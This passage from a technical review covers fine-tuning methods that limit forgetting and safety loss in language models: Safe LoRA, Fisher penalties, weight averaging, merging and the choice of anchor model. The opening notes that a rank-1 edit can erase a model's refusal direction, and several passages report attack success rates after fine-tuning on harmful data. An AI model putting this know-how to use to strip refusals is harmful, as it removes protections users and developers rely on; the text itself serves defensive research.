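W₀ − u × (uᵀW₀)

is a matrix that can no longer write anything along u, and the subtracted part has rank 1. Making this change to every matrix that writes to the residual stream would erase the refusal direction. Low rank is thus weak protection by itself. All of Alssum and colleagues' runs used LoRA with rank 8, including the plain SFT run after which 66% of attacks succeeded.

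Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, also restricts the direction. For each weight matrix, it uses the difference between the aligned model and its base model to estimate which directions matter for alignment. After fine-tuning, it projects the LoRA update onto the space spanned by this difference, but only in layers where the update lies mostly outside that space. The method needs no safety data, but it needs the base model's weights, which developers don't always release. Because the projection ignores sign, it would also in principle allow an update that exactly reverses the alignment training.

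In Alssum and colleagues' tests with 10% harmful data, Safe LoRA cut successful attacks from 76.7% to 24.4% after training on mathematics, but only from 78.3% to 72.4% after training on sentiment classification. In the tests of PACT, Safe LoRA also halved successful attacks after training on mathematics but made no difference after training on news classification.

AlignGuard-LoRA combines a low-rank update with a Fisher penalty. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, split each LoRA update into a part along the directions with the largest Fisher eigenvalues and a remainder. They give an example with two directions, whose eigenvalues are 9 and 1. The Fisher penalty is then

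9 × Δ₁² + Δ₂²

so a change along the first direction costs nine times as much as an equal change along the second. In the full method, this penalty applies only to the sensitive part of the update. A separate, adjustable penalty stabilises the remainder, and a further term discourages the two parts from changing the same weights.

Das and colleagues report up to 50% less alignment drift than with ordinary LoRA, with similar scores on language tasks. But they compute the Fisher matrix from the new task's loss, so its large eigenvalues mark directions that matter for the new task. To check that these directions also matter for safety, they projected updates onto them and found that even small components along them reduced correct refusals. Where the directions that matter for the task differ from those that matter for safety, the penalty will limit learning without protecting refusals. Computing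 the matrix on safe answers to harmful requests, as Springer and colleagues did, would target refusals more directly.

### Averaging weights after training

Developers can also train without any constraint and move the weights back towards the anchor afterwards:

θ_average = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ

Setting α = 0 gives the anchor, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. Trying a new α takes seconds, whereas trying a new penalty strength requires another training run. Wortsman and colleagues popularised the method in 2021 as WiSE-FT, which averages an image model's weights from before and after fine-tuning so that the model performs better on unfamiliar kinds of images.

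The quadratic approximation helps explain why this can work well. Averaging multiplies δ by α, and therefore KL by α². If the task loss is also quadratic, with its minimum at the fine-tuned model, the average keeps 1 − (1 − α)² of the improvement. Going halfway back to the anchor (α = 1/2) keeps 75% of the improvement and only 25% of the KL. But averaging shrinks every change by the same fraction, including harmless ones, and it can leave much of a damaging change in place.

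Averaging also relies on the two models sharing a starting point. The small network from the first part of this report had weights (2, 1, −1, 3), and swapping its hidden units gave (−1, 3, 2, 1) without changing its behaviour. For an input of −1, both versions output 3, but their average, (0.5, 2, 0.5, 2), outputs 0.

WARP, the RLHF recipe with a moving anchor, also averages weights between rounds of training. In each round, it trains several policies from the same starting model, merges them, and averages the result with that starting model to get the next round's starting model.

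Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) made the main early comparison of averaging with other methods in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. The alignment tax is the loss of other abilities during alignment training. The researchers trained OpenLLaMA 3B to follow instructions and then to be helpful and harmless, mostly by sampling 32 answers to each prompt and fine-tuning on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got worse.

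Early stopping, L1 and L2 weight penalties, LoRA and a penalty on output probabilities all reduced the tax but also lowered reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all of them. It also did much better than a KL penalty in a separate test with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. That test covered only three penalty strengths, though, and training collapsed when the penalty coefficient β was below 0.05. Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. Lin and colleagues suggest that the 1.6 billion replayed tokens were too few to represent everything in a pretraining set of 1.2 trillion.

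They recommend an α of 0.2, which they say reduces the tax without hurting alignment. By their formula, this gives the RLHF model only 20% of the weight, so the bowl-shaped approximation would predict losing most of the reward gain. Either the approximation fails badly here or they label α the other way round in their experiments.

The best ratio also varied by layer. Averaging only the first 8 of the 26 layers improved both the reward and the other abilities. Lin and colleagues therefore chose separate ratios for the early, middle and late layers. For Zephyr 7B, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 on a test of instruction-following from 8.1% to 9.3% and slightly improved reading comprehension and translation.

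### Merging to restore safety

Averaging an aligned model with its base model recovers older abilities but can dilute alignment. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with their base models to make their stated confidence match their accuracy. As the base model's share grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, fell to near the base model's. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely moved.

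The paper argues that any such merge is at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. This isn't mathematically guaranteed, because a merged model can behave unlike either of the models averaged to make it. For a developer whose users expect refusals, the relevant comparison is with the aligned model.

Restoring safety after fine-tuning on a new task requires using the aligned model as the anchor instead. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which merging reversed the safety damage from fine-tuning. It also describes extrapolation, which raises α above 1 to move a model further in the direction of its alignment training. The survey warns that a merged model may be safe at some levels of capability and unsafe at others, so an average safety score isn't enough.

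Alssum and colleagues tested a merging method called MagMax. It records how far each weight has moved from its base-model value after safety training and again after training on the new task, then keeps the larger of the two changes. After training on mathematics, this cut successful attacks from 66% to 16% and lowered the task score from 24.8 to 22.8. After training on code, it cut successful attacks from 46.4% to 9.3%, but the coding score fell from 20.7 to 14.6. MagMax doesn't measure which weights matter for refusals. It treats larger changes as more important, so it can overwrite a small but necessary one.

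Replay did better than merging here on both safety and coding, while Lin and colleagues found the reverse on two of their three kinds of ability. The most likely reason is that they were trying to preserve a broader set of abilities. A few hundred stored examples can represent the refusal of harmful requests, but a small sample can't cover everything a model learns in pretraining.

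## Which measure of distance best predicts forgetting?

A penalty on changes to a model's outputs, activations or weights reduces forgetting only if the distance it measures correlates with the loss of old abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for such a distance by training many models, mostly without a penalty, and checking which measure of change from the original model correlated most strongly with forgetting.

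### Equal gains, unequal losses

The first experiments compared SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct learned three tasks: solving mathematics problems, answering chemistry questions and calling software tools. Both methods used the same prompts. In GRPO, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. For SFT, DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics answers and GPT-4o the chemistry answers. Forgetting was the fall in scores on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction-following and coding. In a fourth task, the robot-control model OpenVLA 7B learned to pick up a can in a simulator, and forgetting meant getting worse at opening and closing drawers.

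Settings such as the learning rate also affect forgetting, so they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between new and old abilities. As accuracy on the new task rose, old abilities barely changed with reinforcement learning but declined with SFT, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. The larger 7B and 14B versions of Qwen 2.5 started with better general abilities but showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT.

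### Nine distances on a toy task

Finding the cause required far more training runs than is practical with language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task called ParityMNIST. A network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so very different policies can score 100%, as they can in language tasks. The researchers first trained a three-layer network on both this task and FashionMNIST, which involves recognising clothing. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

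Reinforcement learning rewarded any label with the right parity. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Each method produced about 500 models, counting checkpoints saved during training. For each distance, the table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve explains.

| Distance from the original network | R² |
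|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs on the new task | 0.80 |
| Squared difference between outputs on the new task | 0.56 |
| Fisher-weighted weight change | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Absolute weight change | 0.34 |
| Squared activation change | 0.55 |
| Absolute activation change | 0.52 |

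When forgetting was plotted against forward KL, reinforcement learning and both kinds of SFT fell on one curve. Activation changes gave a separate curve for each training method, so the same amount of change could mean different amounts of forgetting. Fisher-weighted change also predicted forgetting less well than KL, which is more surprising because its Fisher matrix came from the clothing images and so included information about the old task that KL on the digits lacked. Fisher weighting relies on a quadratic approximation that fails for large changes, which may be part of the reason.

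For the language models, KL on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. This fit is weaker than the one in the toy task, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. The full ranking of distances comes only from the toy task. Shenfeld and colleagues also have no explanation for why a large change on one task should disrupt another.

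Another candidate was the number of weights that change. Earlier work had reported that reinforcement learning leaves most weights untouched, which would make reinforcement learning a natural way to stay close to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this result to rounding in bfloat16, a number format with about two to three significant decimal digits. In bfloat16, a weight near 0.02 can move only in steps of about 0.00012, so an update of 0.00001 rounds back to the old value. When they trained in the more precise float32 format, the models performed equally well and the updates were no longer sparse. The updates also had full rank with every training method.

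### Labels chosen to stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues manipulated KL directly, because a correlation doesn't show that KL itself matters. For each digit, they calculated the distribution closest to the original network's output that puts all its probability on correct labels. Removing the wrong labels and rescaling the rest gives this distribution. Suppose the original network responds to a 4 by giving each even label a probability of 16% and each odd label 4%. The following targets are all perfectly accurate, but they differ widely in reverse KL from the original.

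| Target for an image of a 4 | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| Each even label 20% of the time | 0.22 |
| 0 or 4, equally often | 1.14 |
| Always 0 | 1.83 |

SFT on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did and gave the best trade-off in the toy experiment. SFT on labels from a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network on both tasks. This suggests that how much forgetting SFT causes depends on the distribution it trains the network to match, and that forgetting isn't inherent to SFT.

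The same approach is harder with language. In the limit of many samples, sampling answers from the original model and keeping only the correct ones yields the closest distribution to the original that is always correct. *Retaining by Doing* tested this kind of data under the name Self-SFT, with five sampled answers per prompt. Llama 3.2 1B, trained this way on general-knowledge questions from MMLU, lost 34.6 percentage points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 under GRPO. Forward KL from the original was 39.3 for Self-SFT and 4.1 for GRPO, so training on data from a nearby distribution still moved the model far from the original. Five answers per prompt are a poor sample of everything a model might write, and repeated training on them probably taught the model those particular answers.

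### On-policy training as an anchor without a penalty

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the current policy gives, so each update tends to be a small reweighting of existing behaviour. On-policy training can therefore keep a model near its starting point even without a penalty in the loss for moving away. SFT, by contrast, may train the model on text that it would almost never have written.

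Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on fresh answers from the policy and also makes wrong answers less likely. To test which difference mattered more, Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO and SFT with two other methods on the chemistry questions. One was a simple version of reinforcement learning that used only the policy's correct answers. The other, SimPO, used fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers written by other models. The simple version behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT, so fresh answers from the policy mattered more than negative examples.

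They also prove a theorem about policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO. It treats each round of training as two steps:

1. Take the policy's distribution over answers and discard the wrong ones.
2. Refit the policy to what remains.

The first step finds the perfect distribution with the lowest reverse KL from the current policy. The second minimises forward KL from that distribution to the new policy. If the rounds continue, the policy converges to

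the perfect policy with the smallest KL(policy || original)

among those the model can represent. The proof assumes a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and a perfect policy within reach. The policies must also form an exponential family, in which log probabilities are linear in the adjustable parameters apart from a normalising term. Neural networks generally don't satisfy this, as the paper acknowledges. Finally, each refit must be exact, or the errors must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

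That last condition matters because real training takes one small gradient step instead of refitting completely. Suppose the original policy gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10%, and wrong answer C 60%. The closest policy that is always correct gives A 75% of the time and B 25%, which preserves their three-to-one odds. But if the policy has one adjustable score per answer and training takes small gradient steps, it reaches 99% accuracy with about 95% A and 4% B, because it gives A more often and training therefore reinforces A more. The resulting reverse KL is 1.02 nats, which is above the minimum but well below the 2.30 nats of a policy that always gives B. On-policy training therefore favours solutions close to the original policy, but doesn't necessarily find the closest one.

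Even the nearest perfect policy can be far from the original. Its reverse KL from the original is 0.69 nats if the original solves a problem half the time, and 4.6 nats if it solves the problem 1% of the time. This form of anchoring is therefore weakest on the problems where the model has the most to learn. In a simulation in *Retaining by Doing*, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the policy did at the start.

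On ordinary tasks, though, the protection against forgetting was strong. The table shows the same study's results for Llama 3.1 8B. SFT used answers written by a 70B model. REINFORCE is an older reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't compare each answer with others to the same prompt. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

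| New task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles (Countdown) | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

Two of the tests of forgetting measured safety. In a separate test of general conversation, Llama's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on the arithmetic puzzles, but was 42.0% after GRPO. These GRPO runs used a KL penalty (β = 0.05). The balance of gains and losses changed little without the penalty, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

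### Later tests of the KL rule

*Retaining by Doing* also checked whether forward KL on the new task predicts forgetting. Across two small models, three tasks and three training methods, the correlation was 0.52. GRPO had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. The prediction failed mainly between the two kinds of SFT, where the one with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six combinations.

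KL predicted forgetting even less well across tasks. GRPO moved Llama 3.2 1B by a KL of 70.6 on the arithmetic puzzles with no forgetting, while Self-SFT moved Qwen 2.5 1.5B by only 3.0 on MMLU, and the model lost 14 points on other tasks. So there is no universal safe level of KL, even if KL ranks training runs on a single task fairly well.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) report a weaker result in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They taught models new facts from raw documents, either invented news articles or biomedical texts, and measured KL per token on those documents. The table shows how this KL correlates with forgetting on two tests.

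| Model | Documents | Instruction-following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation is computed from only six training runs. With so few points, chance often produces values this large, and a correlation would need to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. These results don't confirm the rule, but they are only weak evidence against it.

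Padmanabhan and colleagues found a clearer pattern in the damage to individual skills. Ordinary fine-tuning did the most damage to instruction-following, mathematics and coding, the skills that had improved most between the base model and the released one. Across tasks, the correlation between the earlier improvement and the later loss was 0.83 to 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. Fine-tuning seemed to push the models back towards their pretrained behaviour. A single distance can't show this because it measures how far a model has moved, but not in which direction.

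### Drift on the new task and drift elsewhere

KL on the new task is at best an indirect sign of forgetting, which happens on other prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a direct bound for the old ones. If rewards on an old task range from 0 to 1, then

loss of average reward ≤ √( KL / 2 )

where KL is the forward KL per answer on the old task's prompts. A divergence of 0.02 nats limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats, the limit is 100 points and the bound rules nothing out. No such guarantee follows from KL on the new task unless its prompts are similar enough to the old ones.

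In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics and compared the two kinds of drift. They used SFT, RLVR and on-policy distillation, in which the model writes an answer and a teacher model supplies target probabilities for each token. They measured drift with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that compares each model with the average of the two. Here are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with drift in hundredths of a nat.

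| Training | Drift on mathematics | Drift on other tasks | Change in accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 4.06 | 0.34 | +0.23 |
| Distillation from the RLVR model | 4.22 | 0.47 | −0.24 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 1.00 | −2.70 |
| Distillation from the SFT model | 7.08 | 1.94 | −2.72 |
| SFT | 7.70 | 2.63 | −4.50 |

Distillation from Qwen3-8B caused far less drift on mathematics than RLVR did, but more forgetting. Across all eight ways of training this model, the correlation with forgetting works out to about 0.93 for drift on other tasks and 0.44 for drift on mathematics. Xu and colleagues report the same tendency across their other models.

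Drift on other tasks is harder to use as a predictor, though. They measured it on the same tasks they used to test for forgetting, so a developer would need to know in advance which abilities to check. KL on the new task needs no such list, which was a large part of its appeal to Shenfeld and colleagues. The teacher, Qwen3-8B, differs from Qwen2.5-7B in many ways unrelated to mathematics, and the results suggest that imitating it on mathematics problems transfers some of those differences too.

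### When on-policy training forgets

In the table above, the student distilled from the SFT model forgot a good deal even though it wrote all its own training answers. Sampling from the policy determines which texts are used in training, but the target determines what the model is trained toward. That target is close to what the policy already does when the reward is 0 or 1, but it may not be when it comes from a teacher.

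Evidence on self-distillation is mixed. In this method, the teacher is a copy of the model that also sees extra information, such as feedback on the answer. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model trained this way on programming kept its other abilities, and kept them better than a model trained with SFT on the teacher's successful answers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. The self-distilled model learned the first task faster than the GRPO model, reaching 56.4% on competition mathematics against 44.7%. After all four tasks, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% before any training. The GRPO model finished above the original model in every category. The two studies are compatible if forgetting builds up over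 several tasks, since the first trained on only one.

*RL Forgets!* shows that models trained with GRPO can forget as well. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text, on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59.3%, measured right after the model learned each task, to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell about twice as far, from 62.8% to 40.3%. This is consistent with the earlier finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

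They had deliberately chosen recent tasks that were unfamiliar to the model. That fits with on-policy training keeping a model less close to its starting point when tasks are difficult, though they didn't vary difficulty on its own. Training on tasks in sequence also matters, because on-policy sampling keeps each update close to the current policy but doesn't pull the model back to where it was several tasks ago.

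### Predicting forgetting and preventing it

A measure that predicts forgetting well may still make a poor penalty. Among runs without a penalty, a large KL on the new task may be a sign that the whole model has changed a lot. Once training penalises that KL, the model can keep it low by learning less, or by staying close to the original model on the new task's prompts while drifting from it on others. The oracle experiment doesn't settle this, because it changed the training labels and not the loss. Luo and colleagues describe *RL's Razor* as partly crediting the KL penalty for the mild forgetting of reinforcement learning, but that paper's main runs had no such penalty.

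Direct tests of the penalty give mixed results. Padmanabhan and colleagues added the penalty, with a β of 0.1, while training Qwen 2.5 3B on documents. On the news articles, it reduced the drop in mathematics from 13.4 points to 1.1, but it also lowered accuracy on the new facts by 7.2 points. On the biomedical texts, the drop in mathematics grew from 7.6 points to 9.1, and the model also learned less.

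Luo and colleagues tested a penalty computed on the current task's prompts alongside their own method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), which penalises weight changes. After each task, CPO adds the weights that moved the most in each matrix to a protected set. During later tasks, it penalises the average absolute movement of the protected weights since the last task. Luo and colleagues reason that weights that move a lot during a task tend to have high Fisher values for it, so CPO can skip computing the Fisher matrix. In the table, GSPO is a relative of GRPO with no KL penalty. Each cell gives average accuracy measured right after learning each task, then at the end of the sequence.

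| Method | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.3 / 48.5 | 55.9 / 44.3 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 / 52.2 | 48.8 / 42.3 |
| GSPO | 70.1 / 55.9 | 64.7 / 49.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 / 67.3 | 65.3 / 53.8 |

The KL penalty limited forgetting in both models, reducing the fall from about 11 points to 6.5. But in the smaller model, it blocked so much learning that final accuracy was lower than without the penalty. Luo and colleagues conclude that such a penalty limits adaptation without reliably improving retention.

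CPO had the best final accuracy in both models, although absolute weight change was the worst predictor in the toy task. Much of CPO's advantage comes from which weights it protects. In the 4B model, protecting equally many randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, hardly better than GSPO. The form of the penalty also mattered, as penalizing squared changes instead of absolute changes gave 57.4%. Total weight change is a poor predictor because it includes harmless changes as well as damaging ones, but a penalty can target the damaging ones. KL on old prompts also stayed lower with CPO than with GSPO, even though CPO never computes it. The protected set is empty during the first task, so CPO does not protect refusals or anything else the model learned earlier during that stage.

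## Which fixed model should serve as the anchor?

Staying close to an anchor is useful only if the anchor behaves well. The main candidates are the base model, the SFT model and a released model that has already had alignment training. Each has abilities worth keeping, but the penalty will also preserve its faults.

### What each candidate carries

A base model can produce almost any kind of text, but it has had little or no training in refusal. In tests by Qi and colleagues, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 69% of harmful requests, and the chat model to 1.5%. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the chat model with the base model as the anchor. If we treat those rates as probabilities for a single request, keeping the harmful rate at 1.5% adds 1.08 nats to the KL divergence, so the penalty pushes the policy towards complying. Under the closed-form optimum, safe answers would need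 a reward about 5β higher than harmful ones to hold the rate at 1.5%, whereas they would need no advantage if the chat model were the anchor.

An SFT model follows instructions, but its answers tend to resemble its training examples. Suppose the base model uses a good but unusual method for some kind of problem 30% of the time, and SFT on uniform examples cuts this to 1%. Raising the method's frequency to 50% then requires a reward advantage of 0.85 × β if the anchor is the base model, and 4.6 × β if it is the SFT model.

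An aligned release has the strongest refusals, along with any sycophancy or needless refusals its training produced. Starting from such a model can preserve safety with some training methods. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that harmfulness barely changed after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) but rose substantially after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Because it compared training methods, it doesn't show how much an anchor contributed.

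Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that even a perfect reward doesn't remove an anchor's bias. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reward model captures this exactly. With β = 1 and an anchor that gives each answer 50% of the time, the best policy gives A 70% of the time. If the anchor gives A 80% of the time, the best policy gives it 90% of the time. A small β exaggerates the majority view whatever the anchor. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives A more than 99.9% of the time even with the 50% anchor.

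Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety without an anchor. On Llama 2 7B, this reduced the KL divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. But they had to restrict the method to answers that resemble natural language, which is one of an anchor's usual functions.

### Why RLHF settled on the SFT model

In standard RLHF, the reward model is trained on comparisons of the SFT model's own answers, so its scores are most reliable for answers similar to those. Reinforcement learning also starts from the SFT model, so with that model as the anchor, the penalty is zero at first. Anchoring to the base model would penalise the policy from the first step for following instructions, which it learned to do during SFT.

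Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, contrast anchoring to a fixed model with the original use of PPO, which kept each new policy close to the previous one. RLHF added a fixed anchor, and InstructGPT and Anthropic's early Claude models both used the SFT model for this purpose.

When reinforcement learning starts from the base model, as in the RL-Zero version of OLMo 3, the policy begins at distance zero from that model. By the same reasoning, the base model is then the natural anchor for any KL penalty the recipe includes. If a program checks the answers, there is also no reason to keep the policy near text that a reward model has seen.

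### How the anchor affects DPO

DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the policy's odds of giving the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to the anchor's odds. The loss for each pair is

−ln σ( β × (policy's log-odds − anchor's log-odds) )

where σ is the logistic function and the log-odds are ln(probability of the preferred answer / probability of the rejected one). The strength of each update is proportional to

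weight = 1 / ( 1 + exp( β × (policy's log-odds − anchor's log-odds) ) )

Training usually starts with the policy equal to the anchor, so every pair has a weight of ½. The weight falls as the policy improves on the anchor, even if the policy still makes the rejected answer more likely than the preferred one. Suppose the anchor makes the rejected answer 100 times as likely as the preferred one. With β = 1, the weight has fallen to 0.01 by the time the policy makes the two equally likely. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.39.

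*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, by Yuan, Yu and colleagues, identifies this early weakening as a flaw in DPO. The weakening follows from the closed-form optimum, which carries over the anchor's mistakes.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tested ten possible anchors, from GPT-2 to Gemma 7B, and found that they ranked pairs of responses poorly on most preference datasets. *Keep the Best, Forget the REST* reports that when the anchor agrees poorly with human preferences, ambiguous pairs can dominate DPO's updates. It proposes leaving out the most ambiguous pairs.

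### Borrowing a stronger anchor

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) kept the starting model fixed and changed only the anchor. They used 64,000 pairs scored by GPT-4 to further train two SFT models, one built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2 7B. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 instructions with its own. The table gives the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for GPT-4's preference for long answers, at the best of five penalty strengths.

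| Anchor | Mistral SFT model | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| The SFT model itself | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

The two borrowed anchors themselves scored 20.55 and 34.40, but the stronger one wasn't always the better choice. Liu and colleagues suggest that an anchor has to be similar to the model in training, since each model did best with an anchor from its own family. The evidence covers only two starting models, and Tulu 2's gain from the Llama 3 anchor is 0.7 points, which is less than the sampling error of about one point on 804 instructions. The four-point gain for the Mistral model is more convincing.

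The best penalty strength, β, also depended on the anchor. With the SFT model as the anchor, the best β was 0.01 or 0.02, well below the 0.1 used in two popular recipes. With the best borrowed anchor, it was 1.0 for both models. A model has to move away from an SFT anchor to improve on it, so a strong penalty gets in the way. When the anchor is a stronger model, a strong penalty helps by pulling the fine-tuned model towards it. The Mistral model ended just below its anchor's score.

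*Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) deliberately uses the anchor as a teacher, in a variant of DPO that trains only on selected tokens. It recommends either a larger model or one of the same size already trained with DPO on the same data. Liu and colleagues tried the second option with ordinary DPO, retraining the Mistral SFT model with its own DPO-trained version as the anchor, but the score rose only from 16.24 to 16.75.

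*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to separate the anchor from the starting model. It describes the anchor as setting how much weight each training pair gets. When the anchor and the starting model are identical, every pair starts with the same weight, which the paper argues can waste data and limit performance. It proposes using a separate "guiding" anchor.

These tests measured how well models follow instructions. They didn't test whether a model also picks up a borrowed anchor's refusals, or its faults.

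### Choosing among SFT checkpoints

SFT produces many checkpoints, so a developer who has settled on an SFT anchor must still choose one. Developers usually choose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out examples. *Select Before Use* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this was often a poor choice. That loss measures how well a model imitates example answers, while preference training needs a model that can tell better answers from worse ones.

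An alternative method, RewardRank, estimates how well each checkpoint already agrees with the preference data, without further training. On the popular Zephyr recipe, choosing checkpoints this way raised the length-controlled win rate by up to 67.6% relative to the baselines. A gain of that size would raise a 10% win rate to about 16.8%.

The chosen checkpoint was both the starting model and the anchor, so the improvement may have come from a better start, a better anchor or both. The result therefore doesn't show that changing only the anchor would help as much. Most developers use one checkpoint for both roles, so the distinction matters little to them.

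### Base and SFT anchors compared on harm

In *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024), Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues compared base and SFT anchors on bias against gender-diverse people. They had models continue sentences in which a person discloses a gender identity, such as "Alex is genderfluid". A classifier marked each continuation as positive, neutral or negative about the person. The table gives the percentage of negative continuations for transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people, minus the percentage for people with binary identities. Both kinds of DPO used a β of 0.1.

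| Model | Base | After SFT | DPO with base anchor | DPO with SFT anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

The gap was smaller with the base anchor in all four cases, but it was clearly smaller than the original base model's gap only for the two Pythia models. For Llama 7B it barely changed from the original, and for Llama 13B it more than doubled.

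SFT itself seems to have added much of the bias in the Llama models. Ovalle and colleagues point out that preference datasets include offensive material to show models what to reject. SFT on such a dataset uses only the preferred answers, some of which are biased, so the model never sees the rejected ones for comparison.

Ovalle and colleagues got different results from a second test, which used pairs of stigmatising sentences that differed only in the group they described. They checked which sentence in each pair had gained more probability relative to the anchor. For Llama 7B, the sentence about gender-diverse people gained more in 83% of pairs with the base anchor and 78% with the SFT anchor. The rate was also higher with the base anchor for both Pythia models, but for Llama 13B it was lower, at 74% against 92% with the SFT anchor. This test measures what DPO added to the anchor's bias,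 so a model can have a high rate and still be less biased overall.

The models anchored to the base model also started DPO from it and skipped SFT. The table therefore compares two training recipes that differ in more than the anchor.

Very few studies compare base and SFT anchors on safety with everything else equal. The InstructGPT experiments tried the pretrained GPT model as the anchor, but measured whether it restored reading comprehension. Liu and colleagues held the starting model fixed, but did not use a base model as an anchor or measure safety behaviour. A clean test would start several runs from one SFT model, use the same data and reward function, and change only the anchor. It would also need to compare runs that reach equal reward, because the same β can allow very different amounts of learning with different anchors.

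### Anchors that have lost rare behaviour

Many developers want a small final model, so they first train one on a large model's outputs, a process called distillation, and then do the alignment training. Cha and Cho argue that this order is wrong. Distillation tends to keep common behaviour and lose rare behaviour, some of which may be what alignment training should encourage. If the distilled model serves as the anchor, the penalty for moving away from it makes that behaviour harder to recover.

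For very rare behaviour, sampling is a bigger obstacle than the penalty, because reinforcement learning can't reward answers that the policy never gives. DPO can learn from answers that another model wrote, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO's implied reward, β × ln(policy / anchor), is poorly calibrated where the anchor gives an answer a low probability.

Cha and Cho tested the argument on points in a plane. The true distribution had eight clusters. A larger model could represent six of them, and a distilled version could represent three or four. The reward favoured one cluster. They compared aligning the distilled model directly with aligning the larger model and then distilling it. Both methods produced a model of the same size.

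Over 20 random seeds, aligning before distilling gave higher rewards and placed more samples in the target cluster than distilling first, whether the training used PPO, GRPO or DPO. Longer training didn't make up for distilling first. With a strong penalty, the model distilled before alignment sometimes covered the whole distribution better by spreading its samples widely, but it still missed the target.

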